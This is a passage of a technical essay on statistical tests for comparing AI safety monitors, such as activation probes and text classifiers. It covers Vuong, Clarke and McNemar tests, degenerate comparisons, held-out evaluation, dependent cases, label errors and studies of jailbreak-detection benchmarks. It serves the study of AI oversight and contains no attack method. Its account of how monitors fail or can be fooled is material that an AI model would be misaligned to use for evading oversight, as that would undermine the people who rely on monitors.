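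Suppose the 1,000 outputs came from one long run of an automated agent, and each loss difference had a correlation of 0.3 with each of the next two. Then τ = 2 and r = 0.3, so the variance is 2.2 times as large. The z value falls from 2.53 to 2.53/√2.2 = 1.71, and the p-value rises to about 0.09. If τ is unknown, Golden suggests erring on the high side, although every extra step adds correlations that the developer must estimate from the same data. Stationarity is probably harder to defend for a monitor in use, since attackers change their methods once they learn which ones fail.

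Douglas Rivers and Vuong had published a more general theory for dependent data in 2002. Golden acknowledges that his main result is a special case of theirs, and presents his assumptions as easier to understand and check. Under these assumptions, he proves only that with enough data the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis does not exceed the chosen level, and that the probability of missing a real difference goes to zero as the sample grows. He describes these properties as minimal conditions for a legitimate large-sample test, and they give no guarantee for any particular sample size.

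Golden's theory also covers penalties such as AIC and BIC, provided that the penalty per case shrinks faster than 1/√n. AIC meets this condition because its penalty per case is q/n for a model with q parameters, and √n × q/n = q/√n, which goes to zero. BIC meets it too, although its penalty shrinks more slowly. Developers often penalize large weights when they train a probe, and this penalty violates the condition if its strength per case stays fixed as the data grow. The fitted rule then approaches a compromise between low loss and small weights, and the test no longer compares the two best approximations.

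### Why smoothness matters

The extension requires the loss on each case to have continuous first and second derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Golden gives absolute error as an example of a loss that fails, because it has a sharp corner where the error is zero. The expected loss must also have a single minimum in the region considered and curve upwards in every direction at that minimum. For neural networks, which usually have many minima, Golden suggests restricting the parameters to a neighbourhood of one of them. The test then compares two particular minima, which could belong to the same network.

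Many monitors fall outside these conditions even with log loss. The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues contains units that replace negative values with zero, so its loss has corners. The loss also has flat directions, because every prediction stays the same if the weights and constant feeding such a unit are doubled and the weights leading out of it are halved. Corners in the loss on single cases are often harmless, since averaging over many cases can smooth them out, but a developer still couldn't cite Golden's theorems for this probe.

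The 0-1 alarm loss, which corresponds most directly to a monitor's job, is even less smooth. It is 1 for a miss or a false alarm and 0 for a correct decision. As a weight changes gradually, the loss on a given output stays constant until the score crosses the threshold, then jumps. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so it can't be used to identify the best parameters or estimate how far the fitted ones are likely to be from them.

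A developer might instead fit both families by log loss and use 0-1 loss only for the comparison. The flat-minimum argument then fails, because parameters that minimise log loss generally don't minimise 0-1 loss. Suppose estimation error shifts all of a monitor's scores enough to move 2% of outputs across the threshold. With four times as much data, the typical shift halves and moves about 1% across, but the standard error also halves. The effect of fitting therefore stays the same size relative to the standard error, and a test that ignores it may reject too often or too rarely even in huge samples.

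These objections apply to fitted families. The 0-1 loss causes no such trouble for frozen monitors, because the test cases don't affect their parameters, and Golden's formula becomes McNemar's test without a continuity correction. In the earlier example with 100 unsafe outputs, the old and new versions of a monitor disagreed on 20, and the new one was right on 15 of those. Golden's formula measures the spread of the differences around zero instead of around their mean, which gives z = (15 − 5)/√20 = 2.24 and a p-value of 0.025. The coin-toss calculation gave 0.041, which is more trustworthy because 20 disagreements are too few for a good normal approximation.

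### Clarke's sign test

Clarke (2007), in *A Simple Distribution-Free Test for Nonnested Model Selection*, proposed a sign test, which uses even less of the information in the losses because it considers only the sign of each difference. The test replaces the average loss difference with a count. Kenkel and Armstrong, in the manual for their R implementation, describe the statistic as the number of cases on which one model does better than the other. If neither model had an advantage, the count would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of n/2, so a count far from n/2 would favour one of the models.

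The count has an advantage when the distribution of the differences is highly peaked, with most of them close together and a few very far out. The extreme values inflate the standard error of the average but hardly affect the count. Clarke showed that his test is then more efficient than Vuong's in large samples, and his simulations indicated that such distributions are common in applied research. In textbook theory, if the differences follow a normal distribution, a sign test needs about 57% more cases than a test of the average to achieve the same power. If they follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, it needs half as many. In later simulations, reported in *Discriminating Methods*, Clarke and Signorino (2010) found that a parametric and a distribution-free test could both, to varying degrees, distinguish models of strategic choice from models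 of non-strategic choice.

These efficiency figures assume that the loss differences are symmetric around their centre, so that the mean and median are equal and both tests have the same null hypothesis. With monitors, the differences will often be asymmetric. The sign test's null hypothesis is that each monitor is equally likely to have the lower loss on a random case, which can be false when the expected losses are equal and true when they are far apart.

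Suppose that monitor A has a lower loss than monitor B on 800 of the 900 safe outputs and on 30 of the 100 unsafe ones. That is 830 of 1,000 outputs, compared with 500 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2 ≈ 15.8. So z = 330/15.8 ≈ 21, which overwhelmingly favours A. The result would be the same however much higher A's losses were than B's on the other 70 unsafe outputs.

In an extreme case, a useless monitor gives every output a 1% probability of being unsafe, while a rival gives 5% to every safe output and 90% to every unsafe one. The rival separates the two classes perfectly. But the useless monitor has the lower loss on all 900 safe outputs, because 1% is closer to zero than 5%, so the sign test favours it with z = 25. The Vuong test favours the rival with z = −9.6, because the useless monitor's loss is 4.5 higher on each unsafe output. When safe cases far outnumber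 unsafe ones, as they do in most real traffic, a sign test over all cases mainly measures which monitor gives safe outputs lower scores.

The number of cases on which one model wins also need not follow the binomial distribution that Clarke proposed when the developer fits the models to the same cases. Like the 0-1 loss, this count changes in jumps as the parameters change, so estimation error doesn't shrink relative to chance variation. *A corrected Clarke test for model selection and beyond* (Brück, Fermanian and Min, 2023) provides a correction. With frozen monitors and independent cases, the binomial distribution is correct, apart from ties.

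A developer who wants to use the sign test on frozen monitors can avoid most of the effect of class imbalance by running the test separately on safe and unsafe outputs. Monitor A wins on 800 of the 900 safe outputs, which gives z = 23.3 in favour of A, but on only 30 of the 100 unsafe outputs, which gives z = −4.0, clearly in favour of B.

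## When two monitors are too alike for the standard test

The normal approximation behind Vuong's test breaks down when the two families have the same best approximation. Statisticians call this the degenerate case. Two identical rules have the same loss on every output, so the true loss difference is always zero and has zero variance. But a developer sees only the two fitted rules, which differ because each has picked up different chance patterns in the data. These differences can produce a large z even when neither family is better.

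### Two probes on layers without signal

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains logistic probes on two layers of a model, neither of which carries any information about safety. Family F uses 100 activations from one layer, and family G uses 10 activations from the other. Outputs are unsafe 10% of the time. The best probe in each family therefore always predicts a 0.1 probability that the output is unsafe, so F and G are equally good, and it would be a mistake to conclude that either is better.

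Fitting gives each useless weight a small non-zero value, which changes the probe's log-odds (the weighted sum that it converts into a probability) on output i by some small amount δᵢ. Let S be 0.1 × 0.9 times the sum of δᵢ² over all outputs. In large samples, S follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each useless weight, so it averages 100 for F and 10 for G. The fitted probe's total loss is about S/2 lower than the constant rule's, and the squared changes in loss on individual outputs add up to about S. If the activations in the two layers are unrelated, Vuong's statistic is therefore approximately

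z ≈ (S_F − S_G) / (2√(S_F + S_G)).

With S_F near 100 and S_G near 10, z is usually around 90/(2√110) = 4.3. The test would almost always declare F better.

The estimated variance does not reveal this problem. With 10,000 outputs, the loss difference has a standard deviation of about √(110/10,000) = 0.105, which looks ordinary. More data would not help, because the number of outputs does not appear in the formula. With a million outputs, the average loss difference would fall from 0.0045 to 0.000045, but the standard error would also shrink by a factor of 100, so z would still be around 4.3.

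The AIC correction does not solve the problem either. It penalises F by 90 for its extra weights, twice what F gained by fitting them. This changes the total difference from 45 in F's favour to 45 in G's favour, and z from about 4.3 to about −4.3.

If both probes used 100 activations, their gains from fitting would roughly cancel. But z would then have a standard deviation of about 0.71 instead of 1, so the test would find a difference between equally good layers about 0.6% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. It would also be less likely to detect small real differences.

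### Testing the variance first

For overlapping families, Vuong adds a first stage that tests whether the variance of the loss difference is zero. Its statistic is the sum of the squared deviations of the loss differences from their mean. If the variance is zero, this sum is distributed in large samples as a weighted sum of chi-square variables, with weights that depend on the derivatives of the two models' losses. The developer tests the mean only if the first stage rejects zero variance. Otherwise, as *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* explains, there is no basis for choosing between the models. The R package nonnest2 carries out both stages.

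The first stage works well on the two useless probes. The weights are all 1, so the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 110 degrees of freedom and exceeds the critical value of about 135 only 5% of the time.

The test can fail when the variance is small but not zero. Suppose each layer carries a little information and both are equally useful, so the loss difference between the best approximations has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 outputs, this adds about 100 to the first-stage statistic, bringing it to around 210. The first stage then correctly rejects zero variance, but F still has its unfair advantage of 45 from fitting more weights.

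| Outputs | Typical z, identical best approximations | Typical z, slightly different best approximations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 0.4 |

With 10,000 outputs, the two-stage test would wrongly favour F about nine times in ten. Enough data would fix this, because the real variation between the monitors would then outweigh the effect of fitting, but a developer is unlikely to have a million labelled outputs.

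Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, demonstrated the problem with two regression models, one with 15 predictors and one with 1. She generated samples of 1,000 cases so that the two models were always equally close to the truth, and a test at the 5% level should therefore have rejected 5% of the time. When none of the predictors had any effect, the test without a first stage rejected 31% of the time. The formula for the useless probes gives about 30% for this case. When the predictors had slight effects, both this test and the two-stage test rejected 14% of the time. Shi also proved that the error rate of either procedure can approach 100% when one model has many more parameters than the other. This can happen even with strictly non-nested families, if each contains a rule very close to one in the other.

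The first stage also reduces power. Its statistic measures the same variation that appears in the denominator of z, so it tends to be small when z is large. As a result, the procedure often stops when the second stage would have found a difference. In one of Shi's examples, the two-stage test controls its error rate but loses a lot of power.

### Tests without a first stage

Several later tests skip the first stage. They are designed to control the error rate uniformly, which means that a single sample size is large enough to keep the error rate close to or below the nominal level for every data distribution the theory allows. Vuong's guarantee is weaker because the sample size it requires can grow without limit as the variance of the loss difference approaches zero.

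Shi's own test makes three changes. First, it estimates the unfair advantage from fitting and subtracts it. For the useless probes this advantage is half the difference in the number of parameters, or 45, so subtracting it centres z on zero again. Second, the test adds a constant to the estimated variance, so that z can't become huge just because that estimate is close to zero. Third, it replaces 1.96 with a critical value found by simulation, which allows for the worst case among the quantities that the data can't determine.

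A larger added constant lowers the critical value but makes it harder to detect differences between very similar models. Shi recommends increasing the constant until the critical value is only about 0.1 above the usual one. This loses little power when the two models clearly differ. For example, a comparison with 80% power at a critical value of 1.96 would have about 77% at 2.06. In her simulations, the new test could be much more powerful than the two-stage test, and on a set of voter turnout data it could lead to different conclusions from Vuong's. Her proof assumes independent cases and, like Golden's, smooth losses with a single best approximation in each family, so it doesn't cover the more elaborate attention probes either.

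Susanne Schennach and Daniel Wilhelm took a different approach in *A simple parametric model selection test* (2017), which keeps the normal critical value. *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* describes their device. On odd-numbered cases the test multiplies one model's log loss by 1 + h, and on even-numbered cases it multiplies the other's, where h is a positive number. If the models are identical, the weighted differences are alternately positive and negative. They cancel on average but still vary, so the variance can't be zero. It equals

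(1 + h)σ² + (h²/2)(σ_F² + σ_G²),

where σ² is the variance of the ordinary loss difference and σ_F² and σ_G² are the variances of the two models' losses.

The weighting leaves the larger model's advantage from fitting in place, but adds enough variation to make it unimportant in a large sample. For the useless probes with h = 0.2, z would still be around 2.8 with 10,000 outputs, and would fall to about 0.4 with a million. With h = 1, z would be about 1 with 10,000 outputs. But the added variation also makes real differences harder to detect. If the loss difference had a standard deviation of 0.25 and each monitor's loss had one of 0.6, the weighting would lower z by about 8% with h = 0.2 and by 46% with h = 1. Schennach and Wilhelm provide a formula that balances these two effects. Shi reports that her test has better power and, in her simulations, a more accurate error rate, although Schennach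 and Wilhelm's is easier to compute.

*Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* provides an example with real data. It compares four predator–prey models, three of which add one parameter to the simplest. In two of these three, the fitted value of the extra parameter was practically zero, so the predictions were almost identical to those of the simplest model. The Schennach–Wilhelm statistics for the six pairs were between −0.71 and 0.99, so the test did not choose any model over another. On data from a different pair of species, the same test clearly favoured one of the extended models over two of its rivals.

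A probe may have hundreds or thousands of weights. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) develops a test for models with many parameters. Like Shi's test, it subtracts the advantage from fitting, but it also corrects the variance. The usual variance estimate is too high because it includes the estimation error in the fitted parameters. For the useless probes, the squared loss differences add up to about 110, but the variance of the total difference is only 55. The test subtracts the excess, which brings the standard deviation of z to about 1. A sum of many independent chi-square variables is roughly normal, so the usual critical value of 1.96 works even in the degenerate case.

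The theory requires the number of parameters to grow with the sample size, but more slowly. Liao and Shi report that the test also worked well in simulations with only seven parameters. In their main simulations, they compared a simple regression with one that included a flexible curve, using 500 or 1,000 cases. When the models were equally good, a direct extension of Vuong's test chose the flexible one far too often and the simple one far too rarely, while the new test's error rate was about 5% in each direction. The new test also had more power to detect when the simple model was closer to the truth.

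*Model Selection in Panel Data Models* (Hahn, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to panel data, which contain repeated observations of the same people, firms or other units. Models for such data often give each unit its own parameter, and fitting all of these parameters produces a large bias. For a monitor, the units might be customers. Suppose one of two monitors has a separate constant for each of 300 customers, and the developer has 300 outputs from each customer. Fitting the constants lowers the total loss by about 150. If the loss difference per output has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the total is 0.25 × √90,000 = 75, so the bias is two standard errors. It would still be two standard errors with 3,000 customers and 3,000 outputs from each.

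This bias can mislead Vuong's test even when the models are quite different. Hahn and colleagues correct each model's log-likelihood for the bias and use a standard error that allows for both ordinary and near-degenerate comparisons. Their guarantee applies to large samples in which the number of units and the number of observations per unit grow together. They present theory but no simulations, so it is unclear how much power the method loses in samples of realistic size.

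### Zero-inflated counts and nested risk models

Researchers have often used Vuong's test where its normal approximation fails. A common case involves counts, such as how often a person visits a doctor in a year. An ordinary Poisson model may predict too few zeros, so researchers fit a "zero-inflated" model, in which a share γ of cases are always zero and the rest follow the Poisson model. Many then use Vuong's test for non-nested models to check whether the extra zeros are real. If they aren't, the best value of γ is zero and the two models' best approximations are the same.

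In *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models*, Wilson (2015) simulated 100,000 samples of 100 cases from an ordinary Poisson model and compared the two models on each. The lowest value of the statistic was −0.00082 and the distribution had a long right tail, whereas a normal variable centred on zero would be negative half the time. AIC and BIC corrections don't fix this because they shift the distribution without changing its shape. The misuse is partly due to software documentation, such as the help page for the test in the R package pscl, which gave zero-inflated models as an example of proper use.

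Wilson attributes the failure to the share γ having zero as the edge of its allowed range, a more specific cause than coinciding best approximations. Because γ can't be negative, its estimates pile up at zero instead of spreading out on both sides. Vuong's theory, including his test for nested models, assumes that the best parameters lie inside the allowed range, not at its edge. The same problem would arise if a developer took a weighted average of a probe's probability and a text classifier's, fitted the classifier's weight between 0 and 1, and compared the result with the probe alone. If the classifier added nothing, its best weight would be 0, at the edge of the range.

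DeLong's test, a standard way to compare the AUROCs of two models on the same cases, also relies on a normal approximation and can be misused in a similar way. Demler and colleagues warned in 2012 against using it for nested medical risk models. If the risk factor added to the larger model is useless, the best versions of both models rank every patient in the same order. Their true AUROCs are then equal, and the fitted models differ only through estimation error, as the two useless probes do.

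### Where monitor developers meet the problem

The clearest case is adding activations to a probe's inputs. The old probe is nested in the new one, so if the new activations are useless, the best approximations in the two families coincide. Under the same assumptions as for the useless probes, z is then about half the square root of a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom per added activation. It exceeds 1.96 about 1% of the time with 5 useless activations, 12% with 10, 75% with 20 and almost always with 50. The larger family can't be further from the truth than the smaller one, so the test only has to check whether it is closer. Shi gives a one-sided version of her test for this, which is valid even when both families are misspecified.

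Comparing two sizes of one architecture is harder. The larger network can often match the smaller one's rules exactly or nearly, and it may have millions more parameters. When there are more parameters than cases, none of the corrections can reliably remove the larger network's advantage from fitting, so the developer needs to freeze both monitors and compare them on fresh cases.

Probes on neighbouring layers usually have equal numbers of weights, so neither gains much advantage from fitting. But in most language models each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers often contain much the same information and the probes give similar scores. The variance of the loss difference may then be close to zero, and Vuong's test is likely to be too cautious. Liao and Shi's correction can recover some of the lost power. They also suggest naming one model as the benchmark,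 for example because it is simpler, and keeping it unless the test rejects equal fit. For neighbouring layers, the benchmark could be the earlier layer's probe, because its score is available sooner.

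## What a test on held-out data compares

Vuong's original procedure fits and compares models on the same outputs, so it doesn't work for the many probes that have more weights than training cases. The usual solution is to freeze both monitors and score new outputs. This makes the test simpler but changes what it compares, and the result depends on how the developer collected and labelled the new outputs.

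### More weights than training cases

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would answer a trivia question wrongly. It used 500 questions, and the layers it probed had up to 4,096 activations. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that if coin tosses decide the labels and there are twice as many cases as parameters, a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly half the time. With clearly fewer cases, it almost always can. For a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, twice the number of parameters is 8,194, far more than the 500 questions.

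If a probe separates its training cases perfectly, its training loss is useless for comparing it with other probes. Roy and colleagues avoided this by compressing the activations into between 97 and 184 combinations and penalising large weights. Each probe trained on 400 questions. With 184 combinations, labels assigned by coin toss would still have about a 7% chance of being separable, according to Cover's formula.

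The penalty makes the fitted weights finite but complicates corrections such as AIC, which depend on the number of parameters, because a penalised weight counts as only part of one. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, a direction in activation space counts as roughly h/(h + λ) of a parameter, where h measures how much information the data give about the weight in that direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) sets λ to 10 for its logistic probes. A direction with h = 10 would then count as half a parameter, and one with h = 0.1 as about a hundredth. A probe with 4,096 weights might therefore behave like one with 50 or 500, depending on the data.

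Non-linear probes have even more weights per case. The probes of Kramár and colleagues first pass each token's activations through two layers of 100 units. If the monitored model had 4,000 activations per layer (Google does not publish the number), the probe's first layer would have 400,000 weights, or about 126 for each of the 3,175 training prompts.

### Frozen monitors and fresh cases

When the monitors are frozen and the outputs are new, the developer only has to subtract one monitor's loss from the other's on each output and test whether the mean difference is zero. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed this test for economic forecasts in 1995. It takes the forecasts as given, regardless of how they were produced, and works with any loss, including the 0-1 alarm loss. The standard error can allow for correlation between nearby periods. If the cases are independent, the test is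 an ordinary paired test and gives the z of 2.53 already calculated for the invented monitors A and B.

The null hypothesis is now that these two fitted rules have the same expected loss. It can be false when Vuong's null hypothesis is true, as with the two useless probes in the previous section, which had 100 weights and 10. Suppose the developer fits both on 10,000 outputs and tests them on 10,000 new ones. Fitting noise raises a probe's expected loss on new outputs by about its number of weights divided by twice the number of training outputs, which is 0.005 for the larger probe and 0.0005 for the smaller. The standard error of the difference is about 0.00105, so z is typically around 4.3 in favour of the smaller probe. This result is correct because the larger probe, as fitted, predicts worse, even though the best rules in the two families are equally good.

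Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed a theory for this kind of question in 2006. In their framework, a forecasting method includes the procedure that estimates its parameters, and the amount of data used for estimation stays limited, so estimation error never disappears. Nested models therefore need no special treatment. Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test of whether information available in advance predicts which method will do better.

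Suppose 600 of the 1,000 outputs scored by A and B are short and 400 are long. The mean loss difference is +0.06 on the short ones and −0.04 on the long ones, which again averages +0.02 overall. With a standard deviation of about 0.245 in each group, z is 6.0 for short outputs and −3.3 for long ones. The overall test favours A, but the developer should use A for short outputs and B for long ones. The developer can choose a monitor by an output's length because the length is known before the label, but can't choose by whether the output is unsafe, since the monitors are used to predict that.

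The degenerate case is also much rarer. Under the null hypothesis, the loss difference has zero variance only if the two frozen rules incur the same loss on every case. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found a real example by running the same probes, which detect spam and the sentiment of film reviews, under different computing conditions. At 32-bit precision, changing only the number of texts processed together changed no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations. McNemar's test then has no disagreements to count. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-written text, sets the p-value to 1 in this case and uses the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

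Khatri also found that verdicts can change much more than accuracy does. When probes read the 20th generated token, changing the computing conditions moved accuracy by 0.31 percentage points on average but changed 2.76% of verdicts. The number of verdicts that differ affects a significance test. Suppose one monitor gets ten more cases right than another out of 1,000. If they disagree on 12 cases and split them 11 to 1, the p-value is 0.006. If they disagree on 210 and split them 110 to 100, it is about 0.53. Developers can't tell these situations apart from the two accuracies alone, so they need to save each monitor's result on every case.

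The cases also have to be new to both monitors. Kramár and colleagues made 2,147 long attack prompts by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of code, then excluded 1,711 that matched requests in the training data, leaving 436. One of their probe designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The scores used in that search included some long-prompt data that was used only to test the other designs. This may have given the AlphaEvolve design an advantage, though the team thinks it did little harm because the design also performed well on a different model and other data.

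### One trained monitor or a way of building monitors

The z of 2.53 is evidence that this trained copy of A beats this trained copy of B. That is general enough for a developer about to deploy one of the two copies, but someone recommending one type of monitor over another needs to know whether the result would recur after retraining. A trained monitor depends on which examples were in the training set, their order, and the seed, a number that determines the random starting values of the monitor's weights.

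Suppose that the expected loss of each monitor varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between one copy of A and one copy of B then has an extra variance of 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002, in addition to the 0.0000625 from the choice of 1,000 outputs. The standard error rises from 0.0079 to 0.0162, and z falls to 1.2. Adding test outputs doesn't reduce the variance from retraining, so even with a million of them the standard error would be at least 0.014. With 1,000 outputs, training ten copies of each monitor and averaging their losses would raise z to about 2.2, if the average difference were still 0.02.

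Repeating the training with the same seed does not show how much a different seed would change the results. Khatri did this for every probe and reproduced every accuracy exactly, but points out this limitation.

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the cases into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set. Roy and colleagues used it to compare probes that read the activations before the first answer token with probes that read them four tokens later. They applied a paired t-test to the five differences in AUROC. But any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their cases, so the five results are not independent. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 for repeated random splits, and it is often applied to five-fold cross-validation too. It would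 reduce the t values by a third, which would raise the two significant p-values from 0.012 and 0.038 to about 0.044 and 0.11.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares activation probes with a simple text classifier on 200 outputs, also with five folds. For the paired comparison, it pools the predictions so each output has a score from a probe that did not train on it. This keeps the pairing, but the scores come from five different probes. A score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, which can distort a pooled AUROC. The result also describes the average of five probes trained on overlapping data, none of which is the monitor a developer would deploy.

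### The Gemini comparison

In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed training variation by training 100 probes with different seeds for each probe design. They kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data and measured its error on separate test data. The error was a weighted average of miss rates and false-alarm rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses.

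They then used a bootstrap to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated this procedure for both. The bootstrap draws new collections of seeds from those already trained, selects the best on validation data each time, and compares the test errors of the selected probes. The design the team chose for further experiments averages token scores within a sliding window of ten tokens, with learned weights, and takes the highest average. It beat the plain attention probe with a frequency above 0.996, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design with a frequency of only 0.51, which is no basis for preferring either.

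The team describes its three leading designs as significantly better than every baseline. The evidence is weaker for one of them, which beat the plain attention probe with a frequency reported only as above 0.91.

This bootstrap accounts for variation from the choice of seed, but all probes of a given design were trained on the same prompts, and all probes were tested on the same prompts. A frequency of 0.996 therefore doesn't mean that the chosen design has a 99.6% chance of being better on a new sample of prompts, even one from the same distribution. The result may also depend on very few probes. In an ordinary bootstrap from 100 seeds, the seed with the lowest validation error appears in 63% of the resamples and is selected whenever it appears. The best three seeds together account for 95% of the selections.

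The team faced this problem when computing error bars for its main comparison. For each probe design, it fitted a smooth distribution to the validation and test errors of the trained probes. It then drew a new set of synthetic errors from that distribution 20,000 times, each time recording the test error of the probe that appeared best. The error bar covers the middle 95% of these test errors. The team ran the prompted language models only once, at a setting that removes random variation, so their error bars instead reflect the limited number of test prompts.

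A probe's error bar thus shows how its result might vary with another 100 seeds, while a language model's shows how its result might vary with other test prompts, so checking whether the two overlap doesn't test which monitor is better. The team considers seed variation the larger source of uncertainty for probes, but the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts isn't negligible. A false-alarm rate of 1% on the 812 long, ordinary test prompts has a 95% margin of about ±0.7 percentage points from prompt sampling alone. A bootstrap could cover both sources by resampling seeds and test prompts together and recalculating the difference between the monitors each time.

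### Dependent cases

The calculation for A and B assumed 1,000 independent outputs. Suppose they actually came from 100 templates, with ten variants of each, and the loss differences within a template had a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean would be

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

times as large. The z value falls from 2.53 to 2.53/√3.7 = 1.3, and the p-value rises from 0.011 to about 0.19. The 95% interval for the difference, which ran from 0.005 to 0.035, now runs from −0.010 to 0.050.

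The 1,000 outputs provide as much information as about 270 independent ones. Writing more variants of each template would add little. With a hundred variants per template, the 10,000 outputs would be equivalent to about 326 independent ones, and even with unlimited variants the equivalent number could not exceed 333. Adding a hundred new templates with ten variants each would raise it from about 270 to about 540.

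The simplest remedy is to average the loss differences within each template and run the test on the 100 averages. A developer can also bootstrap whole templates instead of individual outputs. The right group depends on which units the developer sampled independently, such as users, conversations or whole data sources. Gao requires this kind of grouped uncertainty estimate before accepting a claim that a probe predicts better than a text baseline. Gao also requires that no group be split between training and test data.

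*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) shows that grouping related prompts can change a benchmark's conclusions. The benchmark covers 33 monitors from 17 developers. The team made its 6,406 jailbreak prompts by disguising each of 720 base prompts in about nine ways. Two of ten comparisons between monitors on jailbreaks lost their significance under a version of McNemar's test that treats all variants of a base prompt as one group.

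### Many comparisons

Kramár and colleagues report results for 16 classifiers, which form 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about six pairs would appear significantly different. These false positives would tend to involve the same classifiers, because one that scored well on the test set by chance would seem to beat several others.

Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 120 gives about 0.0004, which requires a z beyond about 3.5. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Roy and colleagues tested seven models, and their smallest p-value, 0.012, fails this method because it exceeds 0.05/7, or about 0.007, although they state that it would pass.

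A developer who only wants the best monitor doesn't need to rank all 16 and can instead use the model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011. The procedure starts with every candidate and tests whether all have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the candidate that looks worst and tests the rest, stopping when it can no longer reject equality. In large samples, the surviving set contains the best candidate with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the data can't distinguish the candidates, the set stays large, and the developer can choose from it by cost.

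The critical values usually come from a bootstrap, which can also account for dependence between examples by resampling whole templates. The method can't correct for candidates that the developer tried on the test data and dropped before counting the candidates. AlphaEvolve, for instance, generated about 2,500 probe designs. Selecting among them on data other than the test set keeps the final comparison fair.

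### Wrong reference labels

Every loss depends on a reference label, and some labels are wrong. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the apparent misses on their jailbreak data. Random errors shrink a difference in accuracy but don't reverse it. For example, if one monitor is right on 15 of 20 disagreements and a random 10% of labels are wrong, it will appear to be right on 15 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 14 of them on average.

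With log loss, even random errors in the reference labels can reverse the result. Suppose one monitor always gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 and another always gives it 0.95. Their average losses are 0.001 and 0.051. If 2% of the reference labels are wrong, the averages become 0.139 and 0.110, and the second monitor appears better because it was less confident when the labels contradicted it.

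Labelling errors are a worse problem when they favour one monitor. Developers often have a language model do the labelling, and it may make the same mistakes as a text classifier built on a similar model. Suppose A and B give different verdicts on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and A is right on 65 of them. With correct labels, McNemar's test gives z = 3.0 in favour of A. Now suppose the labelling model repeats 30 of B's 65 mistakes and wrongly agrees with A on 2of the other 35 outputs. A then appears to be right on 35 + 2 = 37 outputs and B on 63, so the test gives z = −2.6 in favour of B. If the labelling model were right on all the other outputs, its accuracy would be 96.8%, which most developers would find reassuring. With the same error rates, a larger sample would make the wrong conclusion more significant.

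One of the test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used contains 2,984 conversations that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled as high-stakes or not. They compared only probes on a different model, so the labels did not obviously favour any of them. If someone used the same conversations to compare a probe with a prompted GPT-4o, the result would partly reflect GPT-4o's agreement with itself.

A similar bias can enter before labelling. For each harm category, Waibl and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 reduce their synthetic prompts to 40, from which people usually chose 30. If Haiku discarded harmful prompts that it failed to recognise, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the monitors tested, tends to miss similar prompts, the test set would be slightly too easy for Sonnet. Two of the researchers approved every remaining prompt, but this did not restore the discarded ones. The effect is probably small, because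 most prompts in the benchmark were handwritten or came from other data sets.

To compare A and B on verdicts, people would need to relabel by hand only the 100 cases where the monitors disagree, preferably without knowing which monitor gave which verdict. When the monitors agree, their 0-1 losses are equal whatever the label is. Estimating either monitor's miss rate would also require checking some of the other 900 cases.

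### Tests in current monitor studies

Recent studies that compare monitors' verdicts often use McNemar's test. Waibl and colleagues use it with thresholds adjusted for the number of comparisons. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) applies the exact version to 30 pairs of models and adds bootstrap intervals from 1,000 resamples. All but one of the 30 p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰. In one comparison, the study's own classifier is right on 1,962 cases that a rival gets wrong, and wrong on 130 that the rival gets right. These counts give a z of about 40, which would still be above 12 if dependence between cases made the variance ten times as large.

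*Semalith v1.4* (2026) declares several differences from Llama Guard 3, Meta's text classifier, significant under McNemar's test before publishing the case-by-case predictions. It argues that gaps of 70 to 91 percentage points in detection rate are large enough to establish significance without them. This is sound if the cases are independent. Suppose one monitor's detection rate on n cases is 70 points higher than another's. Then the number of cases only the first detects exceeds the number only the second detects by 0.7n. The monitors can disagree on at most n cases, so McNemar's chi-square statistic is at least (0.7n)²/n = 0.49n, and a hundred cases would be plenty. With a gap of two or three points, though, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.0004n to 0.0009n.

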